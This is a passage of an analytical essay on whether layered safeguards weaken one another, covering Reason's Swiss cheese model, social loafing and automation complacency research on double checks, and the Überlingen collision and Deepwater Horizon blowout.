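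Reason didn't adopt Rasmussen's idea that people constantly adapt to their surroundings and that accidents grow out of the combined adaptations. Larouzee and Le Coze write that when the two men met in the 1980s, they found that their approaches to both individual error and organizations diverged. Reason sorted errors into kinds, a method that encourages people to look for errors and eliminate them. Rasmussen thought of errors as a by-product of adaptation, which usually goes well. On his view, the pharmacist's shortcut came from learning from experience in the normal way, rather than from a defect that someone put into the system. The pharmacist's experience misled him because the other layers were working.

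### Holes that open and close

Reason's famous 2000 BMJ article adds little about how the layers affect one another. Its main addition is that the holes move, which makes the model less static than critics like Dekker often claim.

But a hole can move without reacting to anything in the next slice. A nurse who misreads a label because someone interrupts her opens a hole for a few seconds, and that could happen just as often if no colleague checked her work. Holes that opened and shut at random, each in its own slice, would fit everything Reason says about movement, and the layers would still be independent. In the article, Reason neither rules out nor mentions a hole that opens because a colleague has started to check.

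The article's discussion of reliable organizations is closer to the subject. Most managers, Reason writes, see variation in what people do as a source of error and try to stamp it out, but reliable organizations treat people's ability to adapt to changing events as one of their most important safeguards. He quotes the organizational theorist Karl Weick, who called reliability "a dynamic non-event". It is dynamic because people keep making timely adjustments, and a non-event because nobody notices when things go right.

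But if nurses adjust to events, they will presumably adjust to each other too. The nurse who slows down when the pharmacy is in chaos may speed up when it has a good month. Reason describes only the helpful kind of adjustment, though he knew how easily people relax. He says in the same article that it is hard, "even unnatural", for individuals to stay chronically uneasy, and he relies on the organization's culture to remind them. In a paper on the paradoxes of safety, also from 2000, he says that an organization convinced it has a safe culture almost certainly doesn't have one. This means that trust in the whole set of safeguards weakens the set, but Reason doesn't apply the idea to how trust in one safeguard might weaken the one next to it.

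### "Never intended to be a scientific model"

In 2006 Reason wrote a note about the model for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organization. His coauthors were Jean Paries and Erik Hollnagel, who had classified the model as "complex linear" two years earlier. Their note, *Revisiting the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents*, concedes that the model is only weakly predictive and offers no detailed theory of how the functions in a complex system "interact and depend on each other", and explains that it was never meant to be more detailed. Larouzee and Le Coze quote another passage, which says that no crucial experiment could refute the model, but it was "never intended to be a scientific model on that level".

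Luxhøj and Kauffeld complained that the model doesn't specify how causal factors are related. Reason agreed, but he didn't consider it a serious objection.

Reason's answer is fair when people use the picture to teach, or to remind an investigator to look at every layer. The investigator may overlook that one layer weakened another, but he can still find out if he asks people why they did what they did.

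The answer is much less convincing when people use Reason's theory to measure safety. In 1990 he wrote that for the pathogen metaphor to have any value, researchers had to find a general set of indicators of a system's health and then show that these were clearly connected with accidents across many kinds of system. That is a demanding standard, of the kind set for a predictive theory. With funding from Shell, Reason and colleagues at Leiden also developed Tripod, a method that used a list of general failure types as indicators. A Mark II diagram refers to these failure types by name. His consulting company later produced a similar method for British Airways' engineers.

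A manager who scores each type of failure and repairs the worst is predicting that the repair will make the organization safer. That may well be right, but it assumes that improving one score won't make the others much worse, and there is no theory of interaction to support that assumption. If a hospital buys a scanner, its equipment score goes up, but nurses may then read labels less carefully, and the hospital will know only if it measures their reading again.

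Reason hoped managers could learn from the research that led to the BMJ drawing where the next accident was likely to come from, so "it was never meant to do that" is true only of the drawing.

Larouzee and Le Coze also quote Reason as saying in 2008 that the truth about accidents is mostly unknowable and matters less than "practical utility". That is a sensible standard for a diagram meant for busy people, but the objection about coupling still applies, because it bears on the practical decision of whether to add another check.

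Larouzee and Le Coze suggest that Reason himself was the first to criticize the model, in 1997, but he was worried about something else. He wrote that "the pendulum may have swung too far" toward tracking down causes far from the accident in time and place. Other writers took up this worry. In 2004, Young and colleagues warned that applying the model rigidly could lead investigators into a witch-hunt for guilty managers when the main cause was an ordinary human error.

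Reason's 1997 qualification concerns how far back an investigator should look, not whether the layers affect each other. An investigator could trace a wrong vial back to the hospital's board, or stop at the ward, and in either case fail to ask whether the first nurse was relying on the second. The remark therefore doesn't show that Reason had anticipated Dekker's objection.

### The rubber band

Reason's most interesting thoughts about layers that weaken are in *In Search of Safety*, the last chapter of his 2008 book *The Human Contribution*. The chapter hardly mentions Swiss cheese. He imagines organizations floating in a "safety space", with high resistance to accidents at one end and high vulnerability at the other. Currents push them away from both ends. An organization near the vulnerable end tends to have accidents or bad scares. These, along with pressure from regulators and the public,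 lead it to add safety measures, which work for a while. Then the managers "forget to be afraid" and move resources back to production, and the organization drifts toward danger again.

This explains how the trade described in the 1997 book leads to less protection. When protection keeps accidents rare, managers become convinced that they can cut it. Reason adds that where accidents are already rare, the number of accidents is a very poor measure of how safe an organization is. Two airlines could have equally good records and differ greatly in safety without knowing it. He therefore thinks managers should treat a long time without accidents as a period of heightened danger, and should check their defenses then.

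Reason's account sounds a lot like Rasmussen's, though none of the chapter's ten footnotes cites Rasmussen. But in Reason's account, the organization as a whole drifts because its managers lose their fear of accidents. Rasmussen's defenses erode one by one, which could happen even if people remain quite afraid of accidents, since they can't see what the others have done.

The second half of the chapter describes a rubber band knotted in the middle and held at both ends. The knot represents the system, and the person in control has to keep it inside a safe zone. When something pulls on one end, he has to pull equally hard on the other at the same moment, or the knot leaves the zone.

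Reason applies this to highly automated systems like modern aircraft and nuclear plants. Their designers have already anticipated most of the foreseeable pulls and installed devices that correct for them automatically, so the operators are left to handle the surprises. To respond in time, operators have to recognize the conditions that come before a surprise, which they learn by experiencing disturbances and recovering from them, in real life or in a simulator. Reason concludes that people who supervise very stable systems are less likely to have these skills than people whose systems are disturbed fairly often.

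In this case, one layer weakens another directly, without a manager's involvement. The better the automatic devices are at absorbing disturbances, the less practice the operators get, and the worse they will handle a disturbance that gets past the devices. This raises the operators' conditional miss rate. It can happen even if nobody is lazy or too trusting, so telling the operators to pay attention wouldn't help, but practice in a simulator might.

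Reason's evidence is only suggestive. He points to field studies of nuclear power, aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and to a study of ships' officers who passed closer to other vessels than they needed to. One explanation was that the officers were keeping their collision-avoidance skills in practice. If so, they were taking extra risks to make up for too little practice, but they may have had other reasons for steering close. None of these studies compares the same operators with and without an automatic layer. Reason also limits the idea, since he expects performance to be best somewhere between near-constant calm and more trouble than anyone can manage.

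Too many problems also weaken a layer. Reason had earlier discussed surgeons performing a difficult heart operation on infants. He found that the more problems they met during an operation, large or small, the less able they were to compensate for them. He concluded that people's capacity to cope is finite and that repeated stress uses it up.

So in a stack of layers, a poor early check can weaken a later one. Suppose the pharmacist's miss rate rises from 10% to 20%. If the nurse who checks after him still misses 10%, their joint miss rate doubles, from 1% to 2%. But she now has twice as many wrong vials to catch and sort out, on top of the rest of her work. If this raises her own miss rate to 15%, the joint rate is 3%. An analyst who held her rate fixed would conclude that the pharmacist's decline had doubled the joint miss rate, when it had tripled it.

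When Reason first described the surgeons, he had also used a cheese for this. It was a Cheddar that stood for their limited capacity to cope, and a mouse nibbled at it each time something went wrong. He never put the Cheddar into the same picture as the Swiss cheese. He didn't think he had to, because he believed, as he wrote in 2008, that models of safety need not be literally true or consistent with one another as long as each captures something important.

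## Do people take less care when another safeguard is present?

Reason and Rasmussen described several ways one safeguard could make people less careful about another, but they had little evidence. Psychologists have tested the idea more directly, usually by comparing people who do a job alone with people who share it with a colleague or a machine. Those with a partner often check less or find fewer errors themselves. The partner sometimes makes up for most of this, but in other cases two people do no better than one.

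### More guards, less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure through common-mode error, social shirking or overcompensation.

Common-mode error is a form of shared-cause dependence. For example, a DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems, but when its tail engine exploded in July 1989, fragments cut the lines of all three. A new guard could do similar damage if he was secretly working for thieves and let them past his colleagues.

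Shirking and overcompensation are both forms of behavioral coupling. Guards shirk when they do less because others are on duty, which psychologists call social loafing. An organization overcompensates when feeling safer leads it to take more risks, for example by storing more dangerous material at a site because the site has plenty of guards. This is more commonly called risk compensation.

Sagan also calculated the effect of shirking, according to *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016). If each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable, a crew of two or three still does better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. The 15% is an assumption, so the calculation shows only that shirking could outweigh the benefit of extra guards.

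Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) uses Sagan's hypotheses to simulate a simple security system on a computer. As guards were added, common-mode errors made the system backfire. Shirking made it inefficient and worsened the common-mode problem, while overcompensation didn't make it backfire. But these results only show what follows from the simulation's assumptions about guards, so they can't settle the dispute over how real guards behave.

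Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, gave the best reply to Sagan in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*. He accepted Sagan's mechanisms and added some of his own, including that guards might stop feeling like valued members of a team. Interviews suggested to him that these additional effects had already appeared at some plants. But he pointed out, as Sagan had acknowledged, that none of this rules out a substantial benefit from more guards. A larger force also makes new precautions possible, such as a rule that nobody may work alone in a sensitive area. To decide between Sagan and Bunn, we would need to know how much less people do when others share the job.

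### Two people watching one machine

Cymek and colleagues measured this in Berlin with a simulated control room for a chemical plant. Each of their 36 participants, nearly all of them students, had to order chemicals, change the coolant and monitor an automatic system that diagnosed the state of the plant's reaction chambers. For example, the system might report that a chamber was too hot and that it was about to cool the chamber. Participants could check the diagnosis by opening two sets of raw readings, or accept it unchecked and continue their other work. They received 144 diagnoses in about 48 minutes.

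Some participants worked alone, while others shared the monitoring with a partner at the next workstation, behind a partition. The researchers told these pairs that only the team's result would count. Participants with a partner fully checked an average of 85 diagnoses, compared with 112 for those working alone. The gap widened during the session because those with a partner gradually checked less and those working alone checked slightly more.

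Together, the two partners checked 125 diagnoses. This is more than 112, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and according to the paper's summary, loafing can "fully compensate" for the gain from a second person. That claim is too strong, because a study with 36 participants can easily miss a real benefit, and the averages suggest there was one.

Someone working alone left about 32 diagnoses unchecked. If two such people had worked independently and neither had relaxed, they would both have skipped the same diagnosis only about 7 times. The real pairs left 19 unchecked, which is roughly half of the improvement that independence predicts. Loafing can explain the whole shortfall. Two people who each checked 85 diagnoses at random would have left about 25 unchecked, more than the real pairs did, so the partners weren't neglecting the same ones. Similarly, the two nurses in the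 earlier example had no correlated errors in their records, although one of them had relaxed.

Participants with a partner felt less solely responsible for the monitoring, but they didn't report being less motivated or doing a worse job, so their own reports would not have revealed the problem either.

The automatic system in this experiment never failed, so the study measured effort but not how many failures people missed. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) measured both in two experiments. People who shared the monitoring with a partner found 25% fewer failures than people who worked alone, and the pairs' combined results were no better than those of one person working alone.

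A 25% drop in each person's detection rate can cancel most of the benefit of adding a second person. For example, someone might find 80% of failures when she works alone but only 60% when she has a partner. If the partner also finds 60% and their misses are independent, together they find 84%, barely more than she found alone. If both had still found 80%, together they would have found 96%.

Two earlier studies, by Domeinski and colleagues (2007) and by Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (*Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, 2013), also found that people checked less and missed more failures when they believed they had a partner. According to Cymek and colleagues, people working alone in those studies already performed so close to the maximum that comparing them with pairs would have meant little.

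### The second nurse

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), a randomized trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, comes close to testing whether the first nurse on the ward would take less care. Pairs of nurses gave medicines in 41 two-hour simulations that contained planted errors. Each pair used both single checks and independent double checks, so the researchers could compare how nurses did alone with how they did as the first of two checkers.

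Nurses with less than five years' experience took much less care when a second nurse would also check. They detected 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Their double checks caught 67% of errors and their single checks 73%, a difference that could be due to chance, so there was no detectable benefit from adding the second nurse.

The first nurse taking less care can't explain all of this. If she finds 73% of errors alone, a 26% advantage implies she finds about 58% as first checker. A second nurse who caught 73% of the rest would bring the pair's total to 89%, but the pairs found only 67%, so the second nurse must have caught only about a fifth of what remained. These figures are rough, because the 26% may reflect statistical adjustment, but they suggest that the second nurses also took less care, or that the errors left for them were harder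 to find.

Among experienced nurses, double checks caught 82.5% of errors and single checks 63.2%, so the share missed fell by about half. Across all the nurses, double-checking raised detection from 66.3% to 77.7%. If the two checks had been independent and each as good as a single check, detection would have been about 89%, so the pairs again achieved roughly half of the predicted improvement. The size of the benefit is uncertain, since the trial's adjusted estimate ranged from 1% to 21%. Double checks also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

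*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found a larger benefit. This is the simulation that ISMP reports, in which double checks did better than they would if the two checks were independent. With 43 pairs of nurses from emergency departments and intensive care and two planted errors, the trial could have produced this result by luck.

In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to spot misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently answered more accurately than pairs who collaborated. This fits ISMP's advice to keep checkers apart, though spotting misrouted trains isn't much like measuring out a child's dose. The published comparison was also between two kinds of double check, so it doesn't show what a second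 person adds.

In hospitals, nurses seldom check independently. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses checked independently for only 1% of those. For 92.5%, one nurse gave the other information that could influence her check. So the nurses almost always double-checked when required, but seldom in the way ISMP recommends.

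Where the rules required a double check, the odds of an error were 11% lower for doses that got one. That estimate is too imprecise to tell us much, because the odds could have been anywhere from 35% lower to 21% higher. Only 231 doses had no double check or an incomplete one, leaving few for comparison. We also can't tell from the study whether the nurses who prepared the doses took less care, their colleagues checked badly, or both.

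The result was better when nurses chose to double-check without being required to. They did this for about a quarter of the remaining doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower. People may check more carefully when they ask for a second opinion because something worries them. But nurses who ask for one may also be more careful in general, in which case the lower odds could reflect their own care rather than the second check.

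An older hospital study found a benefit of similar size. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites its rates as 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with single checks and 2.12 with double checks. This 29% reduction is real progress if it holds up, though the researchers doubted that it mattered clinically. It is also far smaller than double-checking should achieve in theory. A second check that caught 95% of errors would have cut the rate to about 0.15.

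The evidence for double-checking medication is weak overall, given how common the practice is. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review by Koyama and colleagues, found thirteen studies of very uneven quality, ten of them observational. Hospitals' own records can't make up for the lack of good studies. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of why nurses skip these checks, points out that a signature doesn't show that the second nurse checked independently or even paid attention.

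Other industries have the same problem. In *Check Mate*, Watson and Sides write that companies in high-hazard industries often rely on two-person checks and may formally claim them in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. They add that people trust these checks despite a lack of evidence that they work.

### When the partner is a machine

People may also check less because they trust a machine, which researchers call automation complacency. Cymek and colleagues, citing a 1993 paper by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, say this is a particular risk when the machine is highly reliable. A nurse who has never seen the barcode scanner make a mistake has little reason to read the label after it beeps.

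Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, looked for this drop in care in a factory-style inspection task. They asked 42 students to search 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and bad soldering. The pictures were blurred except inside a small square that the students moved with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a student looked at and for how long.

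One group of students worked alone, and the other received boards on which a robot had supposedly already marked the defects. The robot only pretended to inspect the boards. Its marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects. Students working with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

The two groups spent about the same time searching, looked at about the same share of each board, and reported similar effort. The researchers suspect that students in the robot's group looked at the defects without really taking them in. If so, a factory couldn't detect the problem by monitoring how long its inspectors spent on each board.

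The evidence for this isn't strong. The difference is significant only on a one-sided test, which checks only for a loss. On a standard two-sided test, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, above the usual 5% cutoff. The difference could also have a cause other than trust. Students working alone kept finding defects throughout the session, while those with the robot had gone through 240 boards without finding a defect the robot had missed. They may have done worse because they had less practice, or because they had stopped expecting to find anything. Reason's rubber band would predict the same result.

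The robot and student together still worked very well. Students working alone missed about 19 of the 96 defects in the whole session. The robot missed 5, and after a student had checked its work, only 1.7 remained on average. If those students had been as alert as the ones working alone, about 0.8 would have remained. Their reduced alertness therefore roughly doubled the number of defects that got past both layers, but that number was still about nine-tenths lower than when students worked alone. A factory would be right to buy such a robot, but it would underestimate the number of missed defects if it tested the robot and the inspectors separately.

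People often look without noticing in other settings too. *Lean back or lean in?* reports that participants in a 2012 study by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, opened the information that would have exposed a machine's error and still missed the error. Some couldn't say afterwards what they had seen. A 2007 study of experienced pilots found that most looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but didn't notice that the mode was wrong.

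*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes a similar failure between people. In 29 cases, a medication error had already happened but hadn't reached the patient when two nurses did their double check, and they caught none of the errors. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and still missed the error, perhaps because each expected it to be right, or because they were trying to revive a child. A comparison with single checks couldn't tell us which, since neither social loafing nor a confusing task would have shown up as a skipped step.

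Not every experiment with a robot finds that people perform worse. In 2020 Onnasch and Panayotidis had people fill gift bags with colored cotton balls, alone or with a human or robot partner. Those who worked with the robot tended to say they had tried less hard, but people filled as many bags, with as few mistakes, in all three conditions.

Adding a second person to monitor an automated aid may not help much. In 2000, Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone, all using an automated aid. They counted errors of omission, where people failed to act because the aid hadn't alerted them, and errors of commission, where people followed a wrong instruction from the aid. The crews made no fewer errors of either kind. The researchers didn't measure how closely each person monitored the aid, so the reason is unclear. Crew members may have made less effort because someone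 else was there, which would be coupling between them, or both may have trusted the aid for the same reasons, which would be a shared cause.

Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams* that people may similarly accept an AI system's recommendations without thinking them through. This seems plausible and is relevant to having people approve AI agents' actions, but the paper is a conceptual review and doesn't measure the effect.

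### What makes people relax, or not

The most useful finding is that people check more when they expect feedback on their individual performance. In Cymek's 2018 experiments, people who shared the monitoring and expected this feedback checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, so these pairs had an advantage over one person. The 2013 study by Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel also found that people checked more when they expected individual feedback.

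This suggests that a hospital could get the first nurse to take more care without removing the second. It could put a few harmless dummy errors in the trays and tell each nurse how many she caught. The experiments were short, though, and participants had no reason to doubt that they would get feedback. Nurses who get none for a year might become less careful again.

Keeping checkers apart is not enough to prevent loafing. The students in the chemical plant worked behind partitions and weren't allowed to talk, but they still loafed. So did the less experienced nurses in the 2026 trial, whose double checks were supposed to be independent. Even when two nurses work separately, the first knows that someone will check after her.

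Seeing the other person's results can also make people less careful. In a 2022 study by Cymek and Manzey, two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second checker could see that the first rarely made a mistake, he checked less often over time and missed more of the defects the first had let through. Hiding the first checker's results would have made it harder for the second to learn how reliable the first was.

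Karau and Williams, who reviewed the research on social loafing in 1993, concluded that people loaf more when they expect a coworker to do well, when nobody can identify their contribution, when it duplicates someone else's, or when they don't think the task matters. A second check of a routine medicine can meet all these conditions.

If people relax most when their partner is reliable, they relax most when relaxing does the least harm. A nurse who follows a pharmacist who almost never errs has few errors to catch, and her time might do more good elsewhere. But she judges him by his record. If the manufacturer changes its labels and he starts to miss more wrong vials, she will go on trusting him until she notices, and the less she checks, the longer that will take. The robot's sudden failure after three perfect quarters imitates this situation, and the students probably could not have known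 when to start worrying.

People can also work harder to make up for a weak partner, which psychologists call social compensation. This would make the combined layers safer than separate tests suggest, because a nurse who knew that the pharmacist was struggling would check his trays more carefully. Domeinski and colleagues considered both loafing and compensation in their 2007 study, but later papers cite the loafing result. People probably compensate only when they know that their partner is weak and think the task matters enough to do his share. A checker who can't see her colleague's mistakes can't know that she needs to work harder.

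Experience may also matter, though only the 2026 trial among these studies shows this clearly. Its experienced nurses benefited greatly from double-checking, perhaps because they were better at finding errors that a colleague had missed or more willing to speak up about them. We can't assume that students in a laboratory behave like nurses with twenty years on a ward, or that such nurses never take less care when someone else is checking. The field studies can't settle this because real checks are rarely independent, which leaves researchers few good ones to observe.

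### Taking more risk instead of less care

These experiments test shirking much better than they test risk compensation. The researchers fixed the number of hazards in advance, so the students watching the chemical plant couldn't run more reactions when they had a partner, and the nurses couldn't order more dangerous drugs. Such studies can show that people check less carefully, but not that they would have taken on more risk if they could.

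Outside the laboratory, people can often respond to a safeguard by taking on more risk. A driver with better brakes may follow the next car more closely. A hospital with a second nurse on duty might agree to stock look-alike vials it would otherwise have refused, which resembles the trade-off between production and protection that Reason described. Even if both nurses checked every vial as carefully as before and their joint miss rate stayed the same, more wrong vials would reach patients because more had entered the ward.

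The distinction also affects what a hospital should measure. If it counts only the share of wrong vials that its nurses catch, it will notice a nurse who relaxes but not a buyer who takes more chances. It would also have to count how many wrong vials arrive before and after it adds the second check. Sagan's nuclear sites would similarly need to track how much dangerous material they hold, since a larger guard force that does its job perfectly may still leave the public worse off if managers respond by keeping more of that material on site.

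## How did coupled layers fail at Überlingen and on the Deepwater Horizon?

Evidence about how the layers were related has to come from the details of each accident, because nobody can rerun a collision with one safeguard removed, the way psychologists can test people with and without a partner.

Two failed layers were coupled if the second would not have failed had people lacked the first or not trusted it. Otherwise, the failures either had a shared cause or happened together by coincidence. The best evidence for coupling is something recorded at the time, like a conversation or the stated reason for a decision. A coupling explanation is weak if the people involved didn't know the other layer existed, although the kind of coupling Rasmussen described doesn't require them to know.

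### One controller in Zurich

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on both aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the night almost second by second. Several layers should have kept the aircraft apart: the Zurich controllers managing that airspace, a computer alert that warned them of conflicts, the neighboring control centers, and a collision avoidance system in each aircraft.

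Two controllers were on duty, but one had gone to rest about twenty minutes before the collision. When night shifts had three controllers, it became an unofficial custom for one to take a long break when traffic was light, which left two working. The custom continued after staff shortages reduced the shift to two, so only one was left working on quiet nights. Managers had tolerated this for years. It looks like the drift that Rasmussen described, because most nights passed without any sign that the center had lost a layer. But BFU doesn't report that anybody let the second controller go because they trusted the computer alert or the systems in the aircraft, so the record doesn't show coupling here.

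The company had an earlier warning. In May 2001 the same controller, also working alone, let two aircraft get too close. He noticed the conflict but misjudged the separation he needed, and he had no colleague to catch the error. The company discussed the incident with him for half an hour and added a scale bar to the radar screens, but it still let one controller work alone at night.

On the night of the collision, the scale bar was missing too. Technicians were changing how the center divided its airspace and had put the radar into a reduced mode, which also removed the visual conflict alert and the automatic matching of radar targets with flight plans. The work cut off the direct phone lines to neighboring centers for about eleven minutes. The maintenance was clearly a shared cause, because it opened holes in several layers at once and would have done so whatever the controller expected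 of those layers.

The visual alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, nearly two minutes before the controller acted. A controller in Karlsruhe got an alert on his own system about two minutes before the collision, and his center tried eleven times to phone Zurich. The rules required Karlsruhe to coordinate with the responsible controller before warning the pilots directly, and it couldn't reach him. The dead phone lines therefore blocked Karlsruhe's warning to Zurich and, because of the rule, its warning to the pilots too.

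Two other problems look like coincidences. A delayed Airbus needed guidance into the small airport at Friedrichshafen, which neither controller had known when one of them left to rest. The backup phone system also had a fault, which BFU doesn't connect with the maintenance. The remaining controller spent longer than he intended trying to phone the airport, while switching between two workstations with different radio frequencies and map scales. These problems did so much damage only because he was alone, since a late Airbus would have been routine with a second controller at the next screen.

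One episode does look like behavioral coupling. When a technician first asked to switch off the main phones, the controller refused because he needed them. A few minutes later the departing system manager asked again, assuring him that the phones would be back in about 15 minutes and that the backup system was available, and he agreed. He gave up one layer after hearing that another would cover for it, but the backup didn't work. We don't know which assurance persuaded him, though, and he might have agreed to a 15-minute gap without any backup.

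Skyguide, the Swiss company that ran the center, accepted that it had not been running its controller training and safety management properly, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. It is less clear how much the maintenance was to blame. BFU concluded that the reduced radar was still good enough for safe operations and that one controller could have handled the three aircraft. Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), written for EUROCONTROL, puts more weight on the technical work, which he says deprived controllers of necessary support and created an "error inducing" environment. These views can both be right, since one controller could have managed the traffic, but the maintenance had removed most of what would have helped him when he failed to.

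A EUROCONTROL workshop suggested a subtler coupling, in which using the conflict alert as a working aid "may have eroded" controllers' own ability to predict conflicts. If so, a controller who lost the alert for a night would be worse off than one who had never had it, much like Reason's operators who get too little practice. The controller in Zurich also didn't know that the visual alert was off, so he might have taken a screen without warnings to mean that all was well.

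The workshop's suggestion is plausible, but the accident is poor evidence for it. The Airbus and the phones are enough to explain why he noticed the conflict late, and in May 2001 he had noticed a conflict and made his mistake afterwards. Supporting the suggestion would require comparing how early controllers notice conflicts with and without the alert, preferably after months of working each way.

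### Two orders that would each have worked

The last layer was the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which uses signals from nearby aircraft to predict their paths. If two equipped aircraft are about to come too close, their computers coordinate so that one crew hears an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend. Both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet when the crews heard these instructions.

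| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic. |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev's crew. |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing's crew to descend faster. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear them. |
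| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev's crew to climb faster. |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. A EUROCONTROL simulation showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had obeyed TCAS. BFU also found that the controller's instruction, though late, would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Each layer would therefore have counted as a success if tested separately on this encounter, so multiplying their separate miss rates would not account for their failure together.

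Neither layer received information about the other's actions. The TCAS computers exchanged data with each other but received nothing about the controller's instruction. No automatic link sent TCAS instructions to the ground, so the controller depended on a radio call from the pilots. The Boeing's copilot was away from his seat when the first warning sounded, which left the captain to fly the descent alone. The frequency was then busy, partly with the controller's second instruction to the Tupolev. When the Boeing's pilots reported, 23 seconds after the TCAS instruction to descend, they both started talking at once, and the Airbus crew called on the other frequency at the same time.

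The radar picture updated every 12 seconds, so the controller could not have seen the Boeing descending until 20 seconds before the collision. He had seen the Tupolev start to descend, considered the conflict solved, and gone back to handling the Airbus.

International rules had deliberately kept these layers separate. Controllers had to treat aircraft with a collision avoidance system exactly like aircraft without one, and disregard the system when giving instructions to avoid other traffic. This was a sensible precaution against loafing, since a controller who counted on TCAS might leave conflicts for it to resolve. But it also meant that the controller at Überlingen gave his instruction without considering that TCAS might be about to give the opposite one. Another rule barred controllers from changing an aircraft's path once its pilot had reported a TCAS maneuver, but it didn't help because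 the controller missed the report.

The cockpit recording gives unusually direct evidence of coupling on the Tupolev. When the TCAS command to climb sounded, the copilot pointed it out, and the instructor in command answered, "He is guiding us down." The BFU believes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend. If so, one layer failed because the pilots trusted another. The pilots were alert, though. They had been discussing the Boeing on their display for more than a minute and a half, and they responded to the controller at once.

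We don't know exactly why the instructor followed the controller instead of TCAS. BFU suggests that he may have had high expectations of air traffic control or doubts about TCAS. He may also have been unaware that the other crew would normally receive the opposite instruction. The documents he had learned from were unclear about which to follow. The Tupolev's manual prohibited maneuvers opposite to a TCAS instruction, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller has priority. The crew had also never practiced TCAS maneuvers in a simulator.

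The two orders came within seconds of each other because TCAS intervenes when two aircraft are dangerously close, which is also when a controller who has noticed late will be hurrying to separate them. But the orders conflicted largely by chance. TCAS told the Boeing's crew to descend because the Boeing was roughly 50 feet lower. If the Tupolev had been the lower one, TCAS would presumably have told its crew to descend, as the controller did, and everyone would have survived.

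The same kind of conflict between TCAS and a controller happened again near Bern in June 2011, according to a summary of a Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum. Air traffic control cleared one aircraft into the path of another, and one crew followed TCAS at first but then followed the controller. The aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. A forum post is a weak source, and we can't tell from two cases how often crews in this position obey TCAS. But the second case makes it harder to treat the Tupolev crew's decision as an isolated event.

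### Confidence in the cement

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon*, killing eleven people. Hopkins, whose 2012 book *Disastrous Decisions* is about the blowout, cites it as a case of safety layers that were "entirely inter-dependent".

The crew had been preparing to close the well temporarily. Cement at the bottom was supposed to keep oil and gas out, but it failed. Every layer after it also failed: an optional instrument test of the cement, a pressure test, the crew's monitoring of the well, and the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed meant to shut the well in an emergency.

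The decision to skip the instrument test is the best evidence of coupling. While pumping the cement, the team got back as much fluid as they put in, which they took as a sign that the job had gone well. They then sent home the contractors who had come to the rig in case the test was needed. But getting the fluid back suggests only that cement didn't leak into the rock, not that it sealed the well. Skipping the test also saved time and money, so a team in a hurry might have skipped it anyway. But the plan called for the test if they lost fluid, which suggests that they would have run it if they had trusted the cement less.

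The pressure test is harder to judge. The crew lowered the pressure in the well to see whether it would rise again. The pressure in the drill pipe rose to about 1,400 pounds per square inch when it should have stayed at zero, but a second line into the well showed no flow. The crew accepted a harmless explanation for the difference and decided that the well had passed. People who believe that a well is sealed will find such an explanation easier to accept. But there was no standard procedure for running or interpreting this test, so a crew with no opinion about the cement might have misread it too.

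After the test, the crew replaced heavy drilling mud with lighter seawater and missed signs that the well was flowing. They may have watched less closely because the well had passed its test. They were also moving fluids around the rig and doing several jobs at once, which would have made the readings harder to interpret even if they had distrusted the cement. Some of the men watching the well that evening died in the explosion, so investigators could not ask them what they had been thinking.

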